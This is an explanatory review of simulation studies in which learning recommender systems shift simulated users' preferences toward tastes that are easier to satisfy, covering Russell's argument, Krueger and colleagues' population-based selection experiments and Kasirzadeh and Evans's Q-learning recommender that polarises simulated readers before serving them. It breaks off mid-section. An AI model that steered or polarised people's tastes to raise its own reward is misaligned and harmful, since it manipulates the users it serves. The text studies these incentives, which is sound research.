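# Simulated users in studies of recommenders that shift preferences toward ones easy to satisfy

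## The claim and the parts of a simulated-user experiment

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show each person from a collection too large for anyone to browse. Such systems choose the videos on a YouTube home page, the posts in a social media feed and the first row of films on Netflix. Most of them learn from what each person clicks, watches or skips, and adjust their later choices to increase what researchers call engagement, a measure of response such as clicks, likes or minutes watched.

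Recommendations also affect people's tastes. Someone with no interest in chess may develop one after a feed recommends chess videos for a month. A system that learns to raise engagement could therefore succeed either by finding what its users already like or by shifting their tastes toward something easier to supply. Since 2020, several research groups have looked for such shifts by letting a learning recommender interact with simulated users, which are small computer programs that stand in for people. They found that the recommender moves the simulated users toward tastes that yield more clicks. How well these findings apply to real people depends on what the researchers wrote into the programs.

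### Russell's claim

The best-known statement of the idea comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping control of advanced AI. Russell considers social media feeds that maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item shown. He says the better solution for such a system is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than just to show items the user already likes to click, because a predictable user will reliably click on the right items. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and that the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind to maximise its reward. He lists the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of NATO among the consequences.

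The argument requires that what a feed shows alters tastes and that some tastes yield more clicks than others. It also requires that a learning system can discover, from clicks alone, which recommendations lead toward those tastes, and that doing so gains more than serving present tastes well. Russell presents this as already happening in deployed systems, which others dispute. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, the blogger zachfreitasgroff accepts the argument in principle but expects that, with current algorithms, noise and the benefit of matching existing tastes would outweigh any gain from changing them.

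### How a recommender learns

A recommender policy is the rule a system uses to pick what to show next, given what the user has seen and clicked so far. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving such a rule by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward the actions that have brought more reward. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) describes recommendation in these terms. The state is the user together with the interaction history, the action is the item or items shown, and the reward is the user's feedback. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, and so represents how a recommendation affects the user.

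A working recommender stores much less than that. In a typical example from *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023), the state contains counts of the user's clicks in each content category over the last hour, the last six hours, the last day and so on, but not the user's tastes.

Rewards arrive one after another, so the training method needs a way to weigh a click now against a click later. It uses a discount factor, written γ, a number from 0 to 1, and maximises the expected value of

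r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present recommendation, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. With γ at 0 every term but r₀ vanishes, and the training is myopic. With γ close to 1 it is long-horizon: at 0.99, a click 69 recommendations away still counts for half as much as a click now. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained both kinds of recommender with the same code, setting the discount factor to 0 for one and 0.99 for the other.

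The discount factor can change which articles a recommender shows. Suppose a reader clicks 40 per cent of the sports articles she sees and 30 per cent of the political ones, and each political article raises her chance of clicking the next one by ten percentage points, up to a ceiling of 80 per cent. A myopic recommender shows her sport every time. Over ten recommendations, however, sport earns four clicks on average and politics earns six and a half. A recommender with a discount factor of 0.99 will learn to show her politics. (If the recommendations never stop, constant politics earns a higher discounted total than constant sport once the discount factor passes about 0.51.) This recommender accepts fewer clicks at the start because it is steering, which means showing items because of how they will change the user's tastes and so raise later reward.

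### What a simulated user consists of

The invented reader is a crude simulated user. Simulated users in the published experiments have three parts, although the simplest ones combine two of these.

The first part is a set of hidden tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans use an example to explain why the tastes have to be hidden. Two students, Alice and Bob, have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. Their click records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. In a simulation, the tastes are numbers that the researcher can read but the recommender cannot. Carroll and colleagues write them as a list u with one entry per feature of the content and describe each item by a matching list x. They calculate the item's value to the user by multiplying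 the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

A choice model then sets out an assumed rule for how a user with given tastes picks among the items on offer. A common one, the conditional logit model, makes the probability of picking an item proportional to e^(βv), where v is the item's value to the user and β sets how consistently she follows her tastes. If she chooses between two items, one worth 1 to her and the other worth 0, she picks the better one 73 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 98 per cent of the time when β is 4. Kasirzadeh and Evans skip this step and describe a user directly by the probability of a click on a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing article.

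The last part is the user dynamics, the assumed rule by which tastes change after the user sees something. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use about the simplest rule possible, in which a user's interest in a topic rises whenever the recommender puts an article on that topic in the top position. They justify it by the illusory truth effect, the finding that people rate a false news story as more accurate if they have seen it before. Other simulations use quite different rules. In one, users harden their views when they see the opposing side, and in another, they drift toward whatever tastes their feed makes convenient to have.

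Steering involves all three parts. A recommendation changes the user's tastes through the dynamics, the changed tastes produce different clicks through the choice model, and the clicks bring reward. The recommender can learn to steer without a representation of the user's mind or a concept of persuasion, as long as it has enough experience to find that certain sequences of items earn more reward than others.

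### Why some tastes are cheaper to satisfy

A recommender gains from shifting a user's tastes only if some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. Carroll and colleagues point out that some may be easier to satisfy because there is more content for them. A football fan can find new articles every hour, while someone interested in medieval bell-founding will run out in a week, however keen they are.

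Separately, Carroll and colleagues note that people with a strong preference for one kind of content may engage more than people with mild preferences. The invented reader is an example, since she clicks 30 per cent of political articles at the start and 80 per cent at the end.

Russell's argument depends on how predictable a user's clicks are, which is easy to confuse with how strong the user's preferences are. Suppose one reader clicks a quarter of the articles on each of four topics, and another clicks every article on one topic and none on the other three. With a random feed, both click one article in four. With a feed chosen by a system that has learned their habits, the first reader still clicks one in four, but the second clicks every time. The second reader is worth more to the system because it can predict which articles she will click.

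More predictable users do not necessarily click more, though, since a person who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable. Russell's step from "more predictable" to "more clicks" therefore holds only for users who predictably click on something the system can supply. In the experiment by Krueger and colleagues, the recommender is scored on how accurately it predicts what the user will click, so users who are easier to predict raise the score directly. Carroll and colleagues build predictability in by making users choose less randomly in some regions of taste than in others. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, polarised users click more, which is a difference in strength rather than predictability. All three studies are used to support the same worry. However, evidence that people with extreme views are easier to predict would bear on Russell's version of it but not on the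 supply of content.

### Shifting, paying and learning

Arguments about recommenders tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence: that users' preferences shift, that shifting them would increase the system's reward, and that a system has learned to shift them because doing so increases its reward.

Tastes can shift without anyone or anything gaining by it. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a person who changes her mind because of good arguments or evidence. They also warn that removing a system's incentive to change preferences does not stop it from changing them incidentally. If the invented reader starts out clicking 45 per cent of political articles instead of 30, the myopic recommender shows her politics too, since 45 is more than 40, and her interest rises to the same 80 per cent. The recommender caused that rise of 35 percentage points without ever choosing an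 article for its effect on her. The tastes of a user base can also change while every individual stays the same, if people of one sort leave the service, and Krueger and colleagues model that departure separately. Clicking can also change without a change in taste. zachfreitasgroff observes that someone who discovers a new YouTube channel will click on its later videos, which may show only that she now knows the channel exists.

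A recommender has an incentive to steer users if shifting their tastes would increase its reward, whether or not it ever does so. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present when a behaviour would raise performance, revealed when a learner with enough capacity and training would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and pursued when the learner actually does it. An incentive may be present but not pursued because myopic training hides it, because the effect of recommendations on users is too hard to learn, or because the system improves in easier ways instead, such as by predicting current tastes better.

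Showing that a system has learned to steer users requires a comparison. Kasirzadeh and Evans propose comparing the policy the system learned with the one the same learning process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later tastes. If the two policies differ in any state, they say that the system "exploits" user tampering, their name for steering. This definition is much better than comparing tastes before and after, but it is too broad. Where recommendations do change tastes, a user who has just seen ten political articles probably likes politics more than her clicks alone would suggest. A myopic recommender that only follows this change will make different choices from one trained where tastes are fixed, so the definition would wrongly count it as steering.

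Carroll and colleagues avoid that problem by comparing myopic with long-horizon training on the same users. But long-horizon training also rewards a system for finding out early what a user likes, so some of the difference between the two policies may come from exploration, and this comparison doesn't completely isolate steering either.

### Why researchers simulate

Both comparisons need something a platform cannot easily provide, either a population whose tastes are unaffected by recommendations or the same people starting fresh with two different systems. A simulator can provide both. Carroll and colleagues give more basic reasons for using one, including that nobody observes tastes. Platforms record what people do and usually assume that this reveals what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) call that assumption mistaken in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users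 Want*, noting that many users seem to regret the time they spend on platforms that study them closely. A researcher with only click records has no true tastes against which to check an estimate of how far tastes moved.

Fixed records are also limited because they only show how people responded to the items an old policy chose. A new policy would show other items in another order, and if what people see changes their tastes, its users would soon differ from any in the records. The researcher therefore needs something that can respond to the new policy's recommendations.

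Real people respond to what a recommender shows them, but a study of steering would have to expose them to a policy that may manipulate them. Carroll and colleagues cite the cost and the risk of harm in collecting data with unsafe policies. Some advocates would accept a controlled version of that risk. *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), reports that Nitzberg, CHAI's executive director, and Olaf Groth want a body like the US drug regulator to organise trials of feed algorithms before they reach billions of people. A simulation avoids exposing even trial participants to the algorithm.

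But the researcher has to specify how the simulated users change. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that tastes in their simulated news service shift "by construction". Their experiment tests whether a change in the training method makes the shift faster or larger, not whether it happens. Carroll and colleagues likewise say that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to steer users, and that real settings may differ.

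## Selecting the best recommenders makes simulated users drift faster

Krueger and colleagues tested how reliably myopic training keeps recommenders from steering users. This training gives a recommender no reason to change tastes for the sake of later clicks. When they added a second process that regularly compared several recommenders and copied the best ones, the simulated users' tastes changed faster and further.

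They call the general phenomenon auto-induced distributional shift, which is a change in the data a learning system receives, caused by the system's own behaviour. A crash-prediction system trained on summer data receives different data when roads are snowy, but it did not cause that change. A system that warns drivers of collisions does change its own data by making collisions rarer, and that change is welcome. The shift is a problem when it improves the system's score in a way the designers did not intend.

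Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden when it is present but not revealed to the learner. They wanted to know whether changing the training procedure but not the score could reveal a hidden incentive.

### Two unit tests

Krueger and colleagues started with two tasks so easy that a revealed incentive ought to show in what the learner does.

In the first, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its penalty is the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimizes the expected penalty in the current round. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected penalty now, but removes the penalty caused by the first number's randomness in the next round. A learner that does this makes its task easier without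 getting better at it.

The second task is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0 | ½ |
| Defected last round | −1 | −½ |

Cooperating loses the learner half a point now and gains it a full point next round, so any learner with a discount factor above 0.5 benefits from cooperating. A learner meant to be myopic has a discount factor of 0 and should always defect. It fails this test if it cooperates, because it is then giving up present reward to improve its own future situation.

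With ordinary training, learners passed both tests almost every time. When Krueger and colleagues added selection among learners, failures became common, especially when populations were large and selection was frequent.

One myopic learner failed the second test without any selection. It used Q-learning, which here means keeping an average of the reward from each action and usually taking the action with the higher average. With a discount factor of 0 and a random move 10 per cent of the time, it kept cooperating in about 80 to 90 per cent of rounds in three of five runs. If its previous move were equally likely to be either action, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½, so it would learn to defect. But a learner that mostly repeats its previous move usually earns 0 when it cooperates and −½ when it defects. This brings the two averages close together, and cooperation can persist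 even though the learner ignores future rewards.

This failure was fragile. In a larger set of runs it occurred in 10 of 30, and only because the researchers gave the learner an invented memory of a defection that had earned −½ and set its starting state to cooperation. Without those two steps, it always learned to defect. When it did learn to cooperate, it was still cooperating in runs of 50,000 steps. A learner may therefore behave non-myopically even when a discount factor of 0 makes its training objective myopic.

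### How selection gets round myopic training

The selection process was population-based training, which *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced as a way to tune neural networks. It trains many networks side by side. From time to time, a network that is doing badly copies the weights and settings of a better one, varies the settings slightly, and continues training. The score that decides which networks are kept can differ from the quantity each network is trained to improve. In Krueger and colleagues' version, copies of the top fifth replace the bottom fifth.

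A recommender's score at selection depends partly on its skill and partly on the users it has at that point. Suppose selection happens every ten training steps. A recommender whose first nine recommendations happened to make its users easier to predict has an advantage when the recommenders are compared. Training never rewarded it for changing its users that way, but selection still copies its weights. Selection therefore works over a longer horizon than training does. A company that tries several versions of its feed on live users and keeps the best performer is running a similar process.

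Selection can favour far-sighted behaviour even when it happens after every step. In an example adapted from Krueger and colleagues, five agents all cooperate with their past selves and score 0. One switches to defection and scores ½, so selection replaces one of the others with a copy of it. In the next round the copy scores ½ but the original scores −½, and a round later both score −½. The remaining cooperators still score 0, so selection starts to replace the defectors with cooperators. This happens even though selection uses only current scores, because an agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated before, and its current score already includes the benefit.

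Krueger and colleagues separated these two mechanisms with control experiments. When they replaced selection with an outer process that maximised total reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. The Q-learner has no outer process, and its failures came only from the correlation between past and present moves.

### The simulated news service

The news environment has ten types of user and ten types of article. A table W holds a number for each pair, the average interest that users of type x have in articles of type y. A second list, g, holds the loyalty of each user type, meaning its tendency to use the service. One visit happens per time step, in four stages:

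1. The simulator draws a user type x, with probabilities proportional to e^g(x).
2. The recommender sees x and picks an article type ŷ for the top position.
3. The user clicks on an article type y, with probabilities proportional to e^W(x,y).
4. Loyalty and interests change.

The recommender is a small neural network that trains on each visit to predict the click. It scores when ŷ matches y. The choice model in the third stage takes no account of what the recommender put on top, so the recommendation affects clicks only through the user dynamics in the fourth. These consist of two rules, where the arrow means "becomes":

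g(x) ← g(x) + α₁W(x,ŷ)

W(x,ŷ) ← W(x,ŷ) + α₂, then W(x) ← W(x) / ‖W(x)‖

Under the first rule, a user type becomes more loyal in proportion to its interest in the top article. This represents self-selection, the tendency of people to return to a source that suits them. Under the second rule, its interest in the top article's topic rises by a fixed amount, regardless of what it clicked. The division then rescales its ten interests to make their squares add up to 1, so a gain in one topic shrinks the others. Krueger and colleagues set α₁ to 0.03 and α₂ to 0.003.

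With these numbers, if all ten types start with equal loyalty and one of them has an interest of 1 in what it sees, about 150 visits take that type from 10 per cent of the traffic to 90 per cent, provided the others' loyalty doesn't change. Raising a type's interest in a topic from 0.3 to 0.9 takes nearly 400 showings.

The experiment used 20 recommenders, each with its own copy of the service. All 20 copies started with the same users and then changed independently. In one condition, the recommenders only trained. The other condition added selection on accuracy, which copied more accurate recommenders over less accurate ones every 10 steps without varying their settings. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials of each condition with matched random seeds.

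### Faster drift, and two explanations for it

With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner. Users' interests drifted faster and ended further from where they began, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single user type typically made up nearly the whole audience.

Krueger and colleagues found that selected recommenders changed users more than unselected ones only above 60 per cent accuracy, and changed them less at low accuracy. The researchers take this to mean that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive that selection reveals.

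The 60 per cent threshold is hard to reconcile with the published rules. Because the squares of a type's interests add up to 1, the printed click rule gives the type's favourite topic a probability of at most about 24 per cent, so no recommender could predict 60 per cent of clicks. Presumably the actual program scaled the interests up or measured accuracy differently. The threshold is best treated as a way to select good recommenders, not as an accuracy level to expect in other studies.

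Better prediction alone could also explain the extra drift. A recommender that predicts well keeps showing each user type the same favourite topic, and interest in whichever topic is on top always rises. Anything that improves accuracy sooner will therefore speed up the drift, whether or not selection favours recommenders for their effect on users. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) makes this point about the same environment, and reports that even a recommender choosing at random caused some drift there.

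Comparing recommenders at equal accuracy helps rule this out, but it pools all time steps, and a recommender that reaches 70 per cent accuracy early stays there longer while tastes keep drifting. Farquhar and colleagues provide better evidence. They reran the experiment with a selection score that no longer credited changes in taste and got less drift at similar accuracy, which shows that some of the drift came from selection rewarding it.

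### What the construction settles in advance

Krueger and colleagues' finding is the difference between the two conditions. The direction of the shift isn't evidence about real people, because the simulation is built to produce it. Under the second rule, simulated users can't tire of a topic or react against it, and every recommender strengthens their interest in whatever it ranks highest.

The general pattern holds as long as users start out fairly evenly spread over the types and loyalty changes faster than interests. Krueger and colleagues suspect that fast-changing interests would force the recommenders to keep relearning what users want, making selection less effective. They also caution that α₁ and α₂ drive different mechanisms and cannot be compared directly.

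People plausibly give up a news app more readily than an interest in football, but the paper has no measurements of either. A researcher would need both rates for a real service to apply the result to it. The condition also means that the effect of selection appears where the audience changes faster than anyone's tastes do, so it is important to know which of the two changes is raising the score.

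### Different tastes or a different audience

Russell's claim is about people whose minds change, but a service can also make its user base more predictable by losing unpredictable users. Krueger and colleagues give the example of an outlet whose inflammatory articles attract readers with extreme views and put off moderates. This change in readership would appear as an improvement in the recommender's performance.

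A change in who uses the service alters P(x), the distribution of users, and is called covariate shift. A change in what a given user clicks alters P(y|x), the distribution of clicks given the user, and is called concept shift. *Inherit4Rec* (2026), a paper on industrial recommenders, divides the drift in its data into these two kinds. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) makes a similar distinction, attributing polarisation of individual opinion and under-representation of some groups to two separate feedback loops. The second loop can operate without any change in taste. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) describes how young people who get poor recommendations spend less time on a platform, which then has less data about them and less reason to serve them well.

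*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) uses a model to show that a change of audience alone can move a platform's averages. Users in the model differ in how well the recommender serves them, and those it serves badly are more likely to leave. In one example, a new algorithm serves the badly served group much better and the well served group slightly worse. If recommendation quality is read as a click rate, the average across all users first rises from 62.5 to about 63.7 per cent. It then falls to about 61.1 per cent as the mix of users adjusts, although each user's own click rate stays constant during the decline.

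Both kinds of change happen at once in the news environment. One visit takes place at every step, however many user types have drifted away, and the recommender is scored on accuracy rather than number of clicks. Narrowing the audience from ten types to one therefore doesn't lower its score, though it would hurt a platform that depends on total engagement. The types that stop visiting also stop changing, since both update rules apply only to the visitor. Much of the gain in predictability could come from the absence of these types.

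The two changes may also call for different judgements. Farquhar and colleagues think a recommender should have no incentive to influence users' tastes, but they accept building loyalty through good service. On that view, the collapse to a single user type would not be manipulation, though a publisher might still regret it.

Even the drift in interests is ambiguous, because the simulation contains no individuals. Each row of W is an average over all users of one type. If the average interest in politics rises among users under 30, the same people may have become more interested, or those bored by politics may have left and been replaced by others. The update rule is consistent with both explanations. Krueger and colleagues chose the first when they justified the rule by the illusory truth effect, which describes how repeated exposure affects one person.

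## A Q-learning recommender that polarises simulated news readers

In the news service that Krueger and colleagues simulated, serving users' existing tastes was enough to shift those tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans, who posted their paper in 2021 and published it in 2023, instead simulated readers who harden their political views only when they see articles from the side they oppose. These readers seldom click on such articles, so a recommender that polarises them has to give up clicks at first to gain more later. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that a recommender trained by Q-learning does this.

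### From recommendation to opinion to click

Kasirzadeh and Evans start with a causal influence diagram, a tool that Everitt, Carey and colleagues developed in *Agent Incentives* (2021) to work out which things an AI system could benefit from influencing. Squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. Arrows run from causes to effects.

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram, the record of past clicks and the current recommendation affect the next record, and the change in the record determines the reward. The recommender can observe all of these. The diagram also has a circle at each time step for the user's hidden opinion, because Alice and Bob, the two students with identical click records, will respond differently to the next article. One arrow runs from the hidden opinion to the next click record, because opinions affect clicks. Another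 runs from each recommendation to the hidden opinion one step later, because what people read affects what they think.

With these arrows, a recommendation can lead to reward either by getting a click, as the designers intend, or by influencing the user's opinion and, through it, her later clicks.

The two definitions build on this diagram. A system has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so and would earn more reward as a result. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden opinion at any step. This roughly means that the recommender has an incentive to steer the user, though they stress that it may never learn to act on that incentive. They use "exploits" only for a recommender that does.

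The diagram alone cannot establish that tampering is learnable. An arrow from opinion to clicks means only that opinions may affect clicks, not that some opinions bring in more clicks than others. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that such a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot show that one exists. Kasirzadeh and Evans nevertheless conclude that learnable tampering is "practically uniformly present" among leading recommenders that use reinforcement learning. That conclusion also requires evidence that some opinions yield more reward than others on those services, which their paper doesn't supply.

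### Why the user is part of the environment

The same work on reward tampering discusses the idea that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. It suggests that if the algorithms' intended task is to serve useful content, they are already tampering with the process that produces their reward. This view is natural because the user's response determines whether the recommender gets a reward.

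Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree, because their recommender's reward function is a fixed rule that gives 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Polarising a reader makes clicks more likely, which changes the transition function, and so the environment, but the reward for each click stays the same. They contrast this with a system that alters how its reward function evaluates a given state. In one hypothetical case from the reward-tampering literature, a system that is supposed to learn whether to collect rocks or diamonds rewrites its own reward function and avoids having it corrected.

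The distinction matters because remedies for one problem may not work for the other. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider four remedies for reward tampering and reject three for recommenders, because those three work only if the hidden quantity has no effect on the next recorded state. A recommender's recorded state consists largely of clicks, which depend on the user's hidden opinion, and the recommender would have nothing to learn from without them.

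The remaining remedy is to reward the recommender for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts, instead of the clicks it gets. Kasirzadeh and Evans accept that this removes the incentive to change opinions, but they worry that the model will go out of date. Someone who became interested in politics for her own reasons would keep getting a feed with little politics.

Even the claim that the incentive disappears depends on how the diagram is drawn. *Discovering Agents* (2022) considers a prediction model fitted to past user data, as is common. A change in how people react to recommendations would change the fitted model and therefore the recommender's behaviour. The paper argues that one can then interpret the recommender as influencing people in a goal-directed way, although the usual diagram shows no incentive to do so.

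### Five readers and three sources

The experiment itself is small. The recommender makes 30 recommendations to one reader, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Five readers take part in training, and the simulator picks one at random for each run of 30. They begin with these probabilities of clicking on an article from each source:

| Reader | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
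|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When a left-wing reader sees a right-wing article, her probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a "polarisation factor", which the simulator draws uniformly from between 1.01 and 1.10. Right-wing readers react to left-wing articles in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans cap the probabilities at 0.75 because a reader who clicks on everything from her own side seemed unrealistic, though they admit the limit is arbitrary. They took the idea that opposing articles polarise readers from work by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

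Only articles from the opposing side change a simulated reader's tastes. They harden her views whether or not she clicks on them, and the effect never wears off. Centrist articles and those from her own side have no effect. Since preferences can shift only in this one direction, the recommender cannot moderate anybody, and the experiment tests only whether it will find the shift and use it.

The recommender's state consists of six counts, the number of articles it has shown from each source and the number of those that the reader clicked. These can combine in just under two million ways. For each combination s and each possible recommendation a, Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward still to come. After each recommendation it moves that estimate some way toward

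r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state and the maximum is over the three recommendations available next. Information about later clicks works its way back to earlier recommendations through this maximum. The discount factor γ is 0.999, so the last of the 30 clicks counts for 97 per cent as much as the first.

Commercial systems tend to use deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the table because tabular Q-learning provably converges on the best policy, whereas a deep network might have settled on a good harmless policy even if a better, polarising one existed. But the proof assumes that the recorded state and the recommendation determine the probabilities of what happens next. Here those probabilities also depend on the hidden opinion, so the learned policy may fall short of the best one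 available.

### Profile, polarise, serve

Kasirzadeh and Evans ran the trained recommender 10,000 times with each reader and plotted how often it chose each source at each step. With a left-wing reader, it shows centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the run, which reveals something about her tastes. It then shows mostly right-wing articles for about another quarter, although she seldom clicks on them. For the remaining half it shows mostly left-wing articles, which she now clicks more often than she did at the start. The pattern is the same for right-wing readers, with left and right swapped.

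All six counts start at zero, so the first recommendation must be the same for all five readers, and the sequences can diverge only as clicks come in. The recommender has therefore learned to infer from clicks which side a reader is on and which articles will polarise her. Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training several times and got the same policy with small variations.

The polarisation rule doesn't apply to the centrist. The recommender shows him articles in proportion to his initial preferences, which Kasirzadeh and Evans take as a sign that it has learned it cannot influence him. But a recommender that had identified him as a centrist would do best to show him only centrist articles, which would get an average of 12 clicks in 30 recommendations, compared with 9 for the proportional split. More likely, the recommender often misclassifies him as a partisan, and the average over 10,000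 runs combines correct and incorrect classifications.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested the recommender on four readers that were not used in training. Two were more extreme, with a 0.5 probability of clicking on their own side's articles and 0.05 for the others. The other two disliked the centre more than the opposing side, with probabilities of 0.35 for their own side, 0.2 for the other side and 0.05 for the centre. The same three phases appeared with all four, which shows that the recommender can place unfamiliar readers on the political spectrum. But all four were partisans who reacted to opposing articles in the same way as the original readers, so the test doesn't show how the recommender would handle readers who react differently.

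### The comparison the definition calls for

Under the paper's definition, showing that the recommender exploits user tampering requires a second policy, trained the same way on readers whose tastes stay fixed. Repeating the training with the polarisation factor set to 1 would have produced one, but Kasirzadeh and Evans do not report doing this. They infer the exploitation from the plots, reasoning that a recommender would not show a left-wing reader so many right-wing articles unless their effect on her raised its reward.

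Another possible reason is that the recommender is still finding out what the reader likes. Even if tastes were fixed, it would sometimes try right-wing articles on a left-wing reader whose side it had not yet worked out. This probably explains only part of the pattern. If the first phase includes four left-wing articles, the strong left reader clicks on at least one of them 87 per cent of the time. After that, if tastes were fixed, the recommender would have little reason to take most of the next seven or eight recommendations from the right-wing source. The plots are therefore good evidence of steering, but they can't show how many of the opposing articles are due to it.

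Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the recommender's reward with the rewards of two simpler policies. One always recommends at random. The other, which they call a baseline, recommends at random for the first ten steps and then picks whichever source has the highest click rate so far. It resembles simple methods for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs.

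This crude baseline earned about as much reward as the trained recommender. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes the result more worrying, because the recommender kept learning to polarise readers even though policies that don't exploit readers offered similar rewards. They note that the baseline may make a few polarising recommendations by chance.

Ten random recommendations include 3.3 from the opposing source on average, which is enough to raise the strong left reader's probability of clicking on left-wing articles from 40 to about 48 per cent. The baseline's reward therefore differs from that of a recommender that leaves tastes unchanged.

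A rough calculation for this reader, using the average factor of 1.055, shows how much is at stake. A recommender that knew her views from the start could show eleven right-wing articles followed by nineteen left-wing ones and expect 14.8 clicks. Showing only left-wing articles would bring 12, so an incentive to steer is clearly present. Having to identify her first uses up much of the advantage:

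| Sequence shown to the strong left reader | Expected clicks |
|---|---|
| 7 left-wing and centrist in equal parts, then 23 left-wing | 10.9 |
| 7 left-wing and centrist in equal parts, then 8 right-wing, then 15 left-wing | 11.8 |
| 10 at random, then 20 left-wing | 11.7 |

The second sequence approximates the learned policy, and the third is the baseline when it settles on the correct source immediately. Over 30 recommendations, deliberate polarisation gains less than one click compared with serving the reader's present tastes, and the gain shrinks as the factor approaches 1. The baseline gets most of that gain by accident. Its similar reward is therefore poor evidence that a harmless policy would have done equally well, and better evidence that a recommender in this environment can benefit from polarising readers without having learned to do so.

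### A richer simulation without the routine

Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their environment as highly abstracted and call for tests with deep Q-learning, longer runs and more realistic users. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis inspired by their paper, makes several of these changes. Each simulated reader has a single political belief between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and the recommender chooses among seven categories of article, from far left to far right. Runs last up to 500 recommendations, and readers who get too many articles they don't want may leave.

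An article shifts a reader's belief by an amount proportional to d(1 − d²), where d is the article's position minus hers. She moves toward the article if the two are less than 1 apart and away from it if they are further apart. Sparr keeps the repelling effect of opposing views but adds an attraction to views near the reader's own. New readers barely change their beliefs until they have clicked on some articles, which Sparr interprets as trust.

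A deep Q-learning recommender rewarded for every click learned to profile simulated readers and then serve them articles close to their views, avoiding both extremes. It did not learn to show them the opposing side, and their beliefs shifted little on average. Readers clicked on 60 per cent of its recommendations, against 61 per cent for a hand-written policy that sampled a reader's tastes for 25 recommendations and then served the category with the highest click rate. The trained recommender lost 15 per cent of its readers, compared with 20 per cent for the hand-written policy.

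This result is consistent with the earlier one because Sparr's choice model removes most of the incentive to polarise readers. The probability of a click depends only on the distance between the article and the reader's belief, and the recommender has articles from every part of the spectrum. A reader on the far left is therefore no more likely to click on a well-matched article than a moderate is. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's environment, by contrast, polarisation can raise a reader's click probability from 40 to 75 per cent. Both simulations fit the same causal diagram, in which recommendations affect opinions and opinions affect clicks, but only the second rewards the recommender for polarising readers.

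In another experiment, Sparr rewarded the deep Q-learning recommender only for clicks on far-left and far-right articles, and it learned to polarise readers. It showed them articles near their own views until they were engaged, then moved on to more extreme ones. Nearly all the readers who stayed ended up at one of the two extremes. Their overall click rate was 59 per cent, slightly lower than under the recommender with no special reward for extreme content.

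## Long-horizon training against simulated users who adopt convenient tastes

Sparr's recommender polarised readers only when clicks on extreme articles were the ones that counted. Carroll and colleagues' recommender has a different reason to prefer some tastes, because in parts of their simulation users choose more consistently and a feed can suit them better. Their users also adopt the tastes they expect their future feeds to satisfy, whereas readers in the earlier experiments reacted to what they had just seen.

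### Tastes and items on a circle

Carroll and colleagues describe each taste and each item by two numbers whose squares add up to 1, so each is a point on a circle and can be identified by a single angle. They divide the circle into 36 bins of 10 degrees each. The angles don't represent any particular subject matter. Their conference slides illustrate the range of tastes with sensationalised news and dry journalism, but the simulation would run the same way for jazz and opera.

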